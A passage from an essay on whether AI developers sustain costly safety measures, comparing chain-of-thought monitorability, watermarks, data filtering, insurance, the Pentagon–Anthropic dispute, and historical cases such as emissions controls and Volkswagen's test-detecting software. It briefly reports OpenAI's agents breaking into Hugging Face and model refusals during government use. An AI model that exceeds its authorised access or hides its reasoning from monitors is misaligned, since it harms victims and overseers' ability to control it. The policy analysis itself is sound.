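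Developers can avoid some causes of less readable reasoning without giving up much. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes besides designs that reason without words. One is accidentally including the chain of thought in the material that graders score during training. Preventing this takes careful engineering but takes nothing away from users. Another, the paper's main subject, is rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted, which developers already have good reason to fix. A cause that is harder to remove is that a single model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training that changes the answer can also change the reasoning.

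Developers could give up much of this safeguard without customers or even regulators noticing, because a model that reasons less readably may answer just as well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. One is that reading a model's reasoning catches more than watching its actions alone. If this advantage shrinks from one model to the next, the safeguard is becoming less useful. Developers would choose their own tests, so the results might not be comparable between companies, but the disclosures would at least show what a developer gave up for a faster or cheaper design.

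### Text watermarks

A text watermark costs almost nothing to run, but two leading developers made opposite decisions about using one. A language model chooses each word from several plausible ones, such as "lovely", "fine" or "pleasant" after "the weather was". A watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices. One word is too little to detect the watermark, but over several hundred words the choices match the key far more often than they would by chance, and software that has the key can detect this.

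Google's version, SynthID-Text, has two modes. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study, one makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers the quality of the text, and the other preserves the quality. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google's researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million live Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The quality-preserving mode didn't lower the ratings, and the effect on computing costs was negligible. Google DeepMind (2024) had by then announced the watermark for the Gemini app.

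Google adopted a safety measure that, by its own measurements, had almost no effect on compute or quality. That small effect seems to have been a condition for adoption. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Axios that even a very sophisticated method would be no use if it couldn't run at the scale at which people use AI.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI also had a watermark, which had been ready for about a year, but that the company hadn't released it. When OpenAI asked ChatGPT users about the idea, nearly 30% said they would use the service less if it marked its text and a rival's didn't. Besides the fear of losing users, the company gave other reasons for holding the watermark back, including a worry that it could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language.

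The text reads equally well with or without the watermark, but some users would lose the ability to pass it off as their own, which benchmarks and compute bills don't measure. For a student with an essay due, that ability might be the whole value of the product. The loss also depends on what competitors do, and the survey question was worded to reflect this.

Google's users had less reason to object at first, because a watermark that only the developer can detect doesn't reveal to a teacher or employer that they used AI. Google also earns most of its money from other products, so losing some chatbot users would have hurt it less than it would have hurt OpenAI. Both explanations are guesses, but a difference in overhead can't be the explanation, because neither company had much.

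### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing the relevant documents from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a series of filters to remove material related to biological weapons, which added less than 1% to the compute for training. A weaker version of the filtering added 0.61%. The share might be smaller for larger models. The filtered models showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, because their users can remove other safeguards.

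The more serious cost is what a model fails to learn about neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology as a whole, as a test case, and then expressed any change in the model's ability as an equivalent change in training compute. These are its results, where a negative penalty means the model improved:

| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment |
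|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |
| Confining biology to part of the model, then deleting that part | 5% | 38% |

General knowledge improved because the experiment kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced the biology it removed with more text about history, geography and culture. A developer that reported only general ability could say that strict filtering improved the model, while a hospital or a chemical company would find that it had lost a great deal of useful knowledge. Averages hide losses like these, as they did with Fable's 5% of sessions.

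The last method in the table would still let a developer sell access to a model's biology knowledge. In one variant, the model was much better at biology before the developer deleted the relevant part, and it still forgot the subject thoroughly afterwards. A company could in principle use one training run to produce a full version for verified laboratories and a reduced one for the public, much as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. Ordinary filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, including customers who would pay for it.

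Finer filters could reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document with one dangerous passage may be otherwise harmless. The researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. It is unknown whether filtering would do the same damage to a frontier model, and only frontier developers can afford to find out.

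OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered out certain harmful data on chemical, biological and nuclear subjects while training its open-weight gpt-oss models. This looks like the narrow kind of filtering, which probably has little downside for customers.

### Cost and adoption compared

Cost alone does not decide which safety measures developers adopt, and the cheapest measures are not the most likely to survive. OpenAI withheld a watermark that cost almost nothing to run, while Anthropic kept the biology and cyber restrictions that most frustrated its customers and introduced similar ones in another model. The compute figures that researchers usually publish are a poor guide to a measure's commercial cost.

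The strong view holds up better if the tax includes every reason a customer might leave. By that measure, OpenAI's watermark carried a high tax, and so did the hidden restriction on AI research once people learned of it. Anthropic also worked hard to reduce the visible burdens it did accept, which suggests it couldn't ignore customers' complaints. It cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%, and cut its biology fallbacks by 85% within two months.

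But the costly safeguards did last while Anthropic was making them cheaper, contrary to the strong view. This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from one company, which markets itself on safety and had one of the most capable models available at the time. The safeguards have also lasted only for months, and a small added cost could take decades to push a developer out of the market.

| Measure | Cost | Whose figure | What developers did |
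|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% overhead and 0.38% more refusals | Anthropic | Anthropic put classifiers into service with Opus 4, then redesigned them |
| Weapons classifiers, 2026 | About 1% overhead and 0.05% of requests refused | Anthropic | Tested in shadow on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Under 5% of sessions at launch, but far more for biologists and security testers | Anthropic | Kept, narrowed and extended to Opus 5.5 |
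| Hidden limits on AI research | Weaker answers without notice | No measurement | Anthropic made them visible within days and kept the restriction |
| Readable reasoning | Perhaps a few percent for avoiding opaque designs, and more compute if a smaller model has to reason for longer | Outside estimates for the first, OpenAI for the second | OpenAI reported weaker monitorability with Astra |
| Text watermark, Google | Negligible compute and no loss in user ratings | Google | Adopted in Gemini |
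| Text watermark, OpenAI | Nearly 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if a rival had no watermark | OpenAI's survey, reported by *The Wall Street Journal* | Unreleased as of August 2024 |
| Filtering of training data | Under 1% more training compute, and a penalty of 7% to 67% on neighbouring subjects when the filter removes all biology | Research papers | OpenAI removed some weapons-related data for gpt-oss |

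## Whether buyers and insurers pay for safety they can check

Cars, steam boilers and textile mills have all had markets where buyers paid more for a product because an outsider had checked its safety, or where insurers charged its owner less, as we would expect if safety can pay for itself. In each, the person who paid was usually also the person who would lose from an accident. Payment was much rarer when the harm fell on someone else, and the evidence so far suggests a similar pattern for AI.

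### Crash-test ratings

If buyers pay for safety they can check, the effect should be strongest with crash ratings, because car buyers can get hurt in their own cars and the testers don't sell cars. The American road-safety agency NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for new cars in 1979. It drove them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, 5 mph faster than the legally required test, so buyers could compare cars that all met the legal minimum. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, added its own test in 1995, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier.

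Cars with good crash-test scores protected people better. A 1994 NHTSA study of real head-on collisions between cars with good and poor scores found that a belted driver in the better-scoring car was 20% to 25% less likely to die. The IIHS reports that drivers of cars with its top rating in the 1995 test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its bottom rating.

Buyers seem to pay more for safer cars. In a 1995 study of cars owned by American households, the economists Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi reported that models with lower death rates sold for more, after allowing for other features. Their estimates imply that a buyer would pay roughly $260 to $370 a year to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000.

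It is less clear that ratings drive this. A 2004 study by Stephen Pruitt and George Hoffer found little sign that televised IIHS crash tests changed sales or carmakers' share prices. In a 2008 survey in Sweden and Spain, recent car buyers ranked safety above price, but most judged safety by features such as airbags rather than by test results.

Carmakers reacted to the ratings anyway. When the European programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four stars a few months later. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it around the end of that year, although the design dated from 1980 and was due for replacement. A company may fear a humiliating rating even if few customers look it up.

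Some carmakers improved only what the test measured. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which a narrow strip of the car's front is struck on the driver's side. Four years later it ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one did well.

The ratings helped people outside the car much less. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the start but published it as a separate rating, and most cars did badly on it for years while their scores for occupants rose. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, so a carmaker that wanted the best score had to protect pedestrians too. Buyers who pay for a heavier car to protect themselves can also make others less safe. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds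 heavier raises the risk of death by about 47%.

People who think safety doesn't sell often cite Ford's 1956 campaign. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, advertised the Lifeguard package, which included stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest. Padded dashboards and seat belts cost extra. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Henry Ford II is said to have blamed the campaign, complaining that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars.

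The sales figures only weakly support the story. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign. In the 1956 model year, a bad one for the whole industry, Ford's output fell about 3%, to 1.41 million cars, while Chevrolet's fell about 8%, to 1.57 million. Accounts of how many buyers ordered seat belts range from 2% to about 14%. Nobody published independent crash tests at the time, so buyers had only Ford's word that the package worked. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of what they would have paid for safety they could check.

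### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Defense Department's computer-security centre published criteria for rating how well a computer system protects secrets. People called it the Orange Book, after its cover. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, to A1. A system rated C2 had to identify each user and keep a record of what they did. For A1, the developer also had to specify the design mathematically and give formal arguments that it enforced the security rules. The centre evaluated products without charging the vendor, and the government was also a large customer for secure computers.

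Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), one of the largest computer makers of the time, spent much of the 1980s building a system to meet A1. Its security kernel was a small program that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines, so that secret and unclassified work could share the hardware without mixing. The system was fast enough for the engineers to do much of their own development work on it. DEC cancelled it in 1990, before putting it on sale.

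Steven Lipner, who managed the project, later explained that there were too few likely customers. Export controls shrank the foreign market, and the system lacked features that buyers expected, such as support for ordinary office networks. Adding a feature meant repeating much of the assurance work, so the kernel would always have trailed systems without a high rating. Its main burden was delay, in a market where ordinary computers improved every year.

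A leak would have hurt the Defense Department, and it did the checking itself. But the officer who chose a computer had a budget and a job to do, and would rarely suffer if secrets got out years later. A large organisation can want a safety measure that its own purchasing staff won't pay for.

Less demanding ratings did better. Federal policy called for agencies to reach C2 by 1992, and mainstream vendors obtained that rating for ordinary products. Microsoft got it for Windows NT 3.5 in 1995, but only for a computer not connected to a network, and the next version was already on sale. This fits the strong view fairly well, because buyers accepted a check that took little away from the product and largely passed over the one that delayed it.

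### Boilers, mills and wiring

Insurers have more reason than most buyers to check carefully, because they pay when a check is wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The company sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors told boiler owners what to repair, and owners who refused risked losing their coverage.

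The business survives and now belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, which also insures AI. But most states did not require inspections, and around 1910 the United States still had roughly 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year. Careful owners were probably more likely to buy the insurance, so it is hard to tell how much safer it made their boilers.

Fire insurance offers better evidence on price. Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium after investing in fire protection. The insurer refused because it charged careful and careless mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other owners escaped this lemons problem by founding a mutual insurance company that inspected its members' mills, turned away bad risks and returned unspent premiums. According to company histories, members saved an average of about half the usual premium in the early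 years.

Later mutuals tested automatic sprinklers and pressed their members to install them. The National Fire Protection Association reports that the death rate in American fires is about 90% lower where sprinklers are present. Fire underwriters founded the association in 1896. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that states and cities almost always adopt the association's model codes because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them.

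Mill owners paid for sprinklers because they would lose the mill in a fire. New York's Triangle shirtwaist factory had no sprinklers when it burned in 1911, and 146 workers died. The building survived, and insurance covered the owners' stock and equipment. By most accounts, the payout exceeded the losses they could show by about $400 per dead worker. They later settled with families for $75 a death. The insurer's costs didn't depend on how many people died, so it had little reason to demand sprinklers or unlocked doors for the workers' sake.

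Insurers also financed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), after the engineer William Merrill inspected the wiring at Chicago's 1893 world's fair. Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying for tests of their products. Few people who buy a lamp study UL's standards, but manufacturers pay for the label because electrical inspectors, insurers and large retailers ask for it. The buyer's neighbors get some protection too.

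### Why companies choose an AI supplier

Business customers often name safety as a reason for choosing an AI model. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. Among companies that had changed models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price and 42% performance. But "security and safety" covers both the fear of leaking customer records and the fear of helping someone start an epidemic. The fear of leaks is surely far more common, because a leak would cost the customer's own company.

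Menlo reported in 2025 that only 11% of companies had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. So the freedom to change suppliers by editing a few lines of code may matter less in practice than it seems, and Leike's warning about small performance taxes relies on that freedom. The survey is old by industry standards, and AI agents that can rewrite a company's software may have made switching easier since then.

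Anthropic is the best test of whether a reputation for safety earns money, but its growth doesn't settle the question. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the previous quarter. The same article quotes the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which says the company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. Prospectuses are cautious legal documents, but this statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers mainly pay Anthropic for safety.

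In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's third-quarter growth disappointing by the company's standards. He blamed a run of models that users found weaker than OpenAI's, and customer data retention problems with Fable. He expected growth to recover because he thought Opus 5.5 was the best model on sale. On his reading, customers care about quality and about their own data.

Contracts are better evidence than surveys because a company that signs one has agreed to pay for something. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees of the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other developers. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover for customers. Liability for deaths, discrimination and AI-driven cyberattacks remains under the limit. Large and small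 customers alike said they accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of vendor, because they have few frontier suppliers to choose from. So developers do sell guarantees, but mostly against lawsuits that customers would face.

Companies also say they would pay to insure themselves. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. According to CSIS, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These were stated intentions rather than purchases, and the cover was for their own companies' losses.

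### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, a large customer of Anthropic, examined the company's restrictions closely and punished it for them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

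Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to recount what happened next. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security work, but it still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the bans, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

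The bans mostly protect outsiders, such as civilians near an autonomous weapon or Americans whom the government might watch. The department could check them without an auditor by reading the contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the designation in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026): "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". The department left because of care it could see, whereas a careful seller in the lemons model loses because buyers can't see its care.

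The department considered Claude unreliable because of the restrictions. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes officials' concern that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Better testing wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a refusal that protects a stranger can endanger the customer.

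The designation also affected Anthropic's other customers, whereas a private customer that dislikes a restriction can only take its own business elsewhere. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. Contractors had to remove the products only if a contracting officer ordered it in writing, but a company that wanted defence work now had a reason to build on a different model.

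Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has tested that estimate. The lost contract was worth $200 million, only about 1.2% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Revenue kept growing quickly after March, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that the model was good enough for the department to tolerate the restrictions for a while.

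The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under a law on the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she ruled it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic had been punished for speaking out.

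On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate or disrupt a system, and the majority held that the supplier needn't intend any harm. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with its government model after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Every AI developer trains its models, so the same reasoning could apply to any developer that builds in refusals the government dislikes.

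In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains shut out under one law while an injunction protects it under the other.

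The case is a reason not to assume that a buyer who can inspect a safety measure will reward it. But the Pentagon has legal powers over its suppliers and a use for AI that few other customers share, so the case doesn't show that hospitals or banks would punish a developer for refusing to build weapons.

### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Most companies that use AI have some insurance against its mistakes without having asked for it. Their general liability policies predate the technology and don't mention it, so the insurer may have to pay. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that over 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Silent cover doesn't reward caution, because the premium is the same for a well-tested AI system as for a poorly tested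 one.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026, and reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff might void the cover just by alleging that AI was used. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year.

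A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but Bloomberg Law describes use of the exclusions as limited so far. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for coverage elsewhere.

An exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, much as Allen's insurer did in the 1830s. According to CSIS, insurers have resorted to exclusions because they can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Claims also vary too widely in size to give a useful average. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion.

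### Cover that comes with a test

A few insurers do what the Hartford company did and examine a system before they cover it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An independent auditor certifies the agent, which must then pass repeated technical tests, and AIUC uses the certificate to help decide whether to insure the agent and at what price. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million to combine the standard with insurance.

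Munich Re agrees with the customer on a target, such as an error rate for a particular AI system, and pays if the system does worse. These are some of the limits on offer, as CSIS and Hindustan Times give them:

| Insurer or policyholder | What the policy covers | Most it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Errors, poor performance and breaches of regulation by a customer's AI | $25 million |
| Munich Re | An AI model that misses its agreed performance target | $50 million |
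| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| OpenAI, through the broker Aon | "Emerging AI risks" at OpenAI itself | Reportedly $300 million |

For businesses that use AI, these limits are large enough to make a test worth its cost. If an audit cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1%, the insurer saves an average of $500,000 a year and can share that with the customer through a lower premium. No public premium figures show whether such discounts exist or how large they are.

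Small companies may soon have more choice of insurance. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, on sale from January 2027, for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or run up huge usage charges. But some of the new policies cover only models the customer has declared, used for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, and Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic concedes developers can't fully control what a model does. Under a strict reading, that exclusion could rule out every large language model.

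Cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to become an ordinary product, suggests that a growing insurance market won't necessarily make customers more careful. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the security scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers' requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced, and by paying ransoms they may have helped to finance the attackers. An insurer that requires a rigorous audit can lose customers to one that asks only for a questionnaire, so insurers face competition similar to that among AI developers.

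### Whether anyone prices a catastrophe

No insurer is publicly known to price the catastrophic risk of a frontier model. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but he told the *Journal* that at that scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay for at most a few percent of them.

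Anthropic similarly warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, and that its insurance didn't cover the full copyright settlement. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Its investors may think a catastrophe is unlikely, but they also know they can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

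An insurer has almost no reason to reward measures against a catastrophe if its policy covers only a small part of the damage. If a developer with $300 million of cover has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the insurer expects to pay $300,000 a year. A safety measure that halves the chance saves the insurer an expected $150,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay one junior engineer.

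Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at the same time. They can cover a thousand factories because the factories don't all burn down at once. If a thousand companies run the same model, one fault could hurt all of them, and CSIS reports that no insurer has yet put a credible price on that risk. The policies on sale cover failures of one customer's system.

When a model harms a stranger, the stranger's own insurer may pay. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, lawyers asked what existing policies would cover. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) concludes that the victim's cyber policy could well pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The operator's own policy is much less certain to pay, since it may require a wrongful act by the operator and not merely by its software. Unless the victim's insurer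 can recover the money from the developer, the accident raises premiums for companies that might be attacked but not for the developer.

Some safety measures make this harder to fix. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it is so good at finding flaws in software, and underwriters were among those kept out. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks had left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models, so they "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer could give chosen auditors private access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised with embedded evaluators, but insurers would need to see enough of the results to set a premium.

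Private insurers faced similar risks with nuclear power. They wouldn't insure American plants at any price the operators could pay until Congress agreed in 1957 to cover losses above a set amount. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers on the nuclear model. CSIS thinks the comparison only partly holds, because there are roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built the leading AI models into millions of business processes. But the law required every reactor operator to carry insurance, so none had to worry that a rival would skip it.

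## Whether rules that bind every seller make costly safety last

If a rule binding every developer worked for AI as compulsory insurance did for reactors, developers could keep safety measures that competition would otherwise remove. Car exhaust is a good test of this because almost all the harm falls on other people, so when drivers pay extra for a cleaner car, the air they breathe barely changes.

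Phil Myers, president of the engineers' society for the car industry, made this point in 1970, when he wrote that individual buyers wouldn't choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market. Johnson reports in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Myers was arguing for that year's Clean Air Act, which most of Detroit's carmakers opposed.

### Catalytic converters

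The Act required new cars of model year 1975 to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 cars (EPA, *Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). Congress based the limits on health and deliberately set them beyond what existing technology could achieve, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's air regulator. Economists call such laws "technology-forcing" (Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, 2016).

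Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", a line that Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* has collected with similar ones from General Motors and the manufacturers' association. Production continued. Most makers met the 1975 limits by fitting a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe whose platinum and palladium coating helps carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen. Around 1980 they moved to three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides. These are the federal limits that Chen and colleagues list, in grams per mile:

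| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1972 | 3.0 | 28 | No limit |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Early emission controls made engines hesitate, stall and lose power, which the industry called a loss of "drivability". Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, estimated how much this loss reduced a car's value to buyers. Under the first standards of the 1970s, that reduction exceeded the cost of the equipment and of the extra fuel. Later technology let makers improve their cars while meeting tighter limits, so later standards added much less cost than people had believed.

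The equipment itself cost between $875 and $1,350 per car by 1981, in 2002 dollars. That was roughly 5% to 8% of the price of an average new car, not far below the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Chen and colleagues found only a minor effect on total sales. They couldn't detect the costs in car prices, though oil shocks and recessions in the same years would have hidden much of any effect. They cite one estimate that makers absorbed the whole cost in the first year of a new standard and passed on two-thirds of it the year after.

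In 1973, Chrysler told newspaper readers that the rules could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying a car and running it for five years, which is over $5,000 in 2002 money. That figure included fuel and maintenance, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of the equipment. But Chen and colleagues found that the industry's forecasts were usually too high and the regulators' too low, and that the industry's were further off.

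Carmakers complied because they couldn't sell a new model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, about twice the price of an average new car in 1975. Imported cars had to meet the same limits, so a foreign maker couldn't win American customers by leaving the converter off. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA also made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel.

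The exhaust rule lasted, and regulators kept tightening it. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than when standards began in 1967. The Spectre case showed that people will accept a slowdown for a while if every seller imposes it at once. Car exhaust is a stronger case, because the costly early measures survived in a competitive consumer market for years, until engineers made them cheap.

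But the full limits arrived late. In 1973 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, gave carmakers another year and set weaker interim limits, as Time reported. Congress added further delays in 1977. The hydrocarbon limit meant for 1975 took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. About a third of petrol cars still had waivers from the carbon monoxide limit that year.

When a law adjusts its requirements to what the industry can achieve, each company has a reason to hold back. Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as Ford or General Motors did, and some people suspected it of stalling. But it was also the smallest and poorest of the three, so it may have spent what it could afford. Honda's new engine had met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the claim that they were impossible to meet. An AI regulator that required a classifier with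 a 1% overhead in 2025 would have faced a similar dispute over feasibility, since only Anthropic could say whether it was possible.

Car owners also had a reason to undo the controls. EPA inspectors in the early 1980s found tampering on about a fifth of the cars they examined, and some drivers put leaded petrol in cars with converters because it was cheaper.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Between 2008 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed speed pattern. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel movement to recognise these conditions. The engine ran its pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, and the EPA later found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 40 times the legal limit.

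The controls had drawbacks for owners. The type in the Jetta trapped nitrogen oxides and had to burn extra fuel to clean itself, which also wore out the car's soot filter. The type in the Passat used a urea solution that owners would have had to top up between services. In the statement accompanying its guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that staff had realised they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the American limit and attract enough customers.

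The loss was small for drivers. Consumer Reports drove two Jettas while keeping them in test mode. The 2011 car's highway fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon, and its 0-to-60 mph time rose from 9.9 to 10.5 seconds. The differences on the 2015 car were about half as large or less. But Volkswagen marketed these cars to Americans as clean, fuel-efficient and lively to drive, so it didn't want to give up any of the three.

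Regulators' own tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. When California's air regulator followed up, Volkswagen offered technical excuses and recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators had refused to certify its 2016 models.

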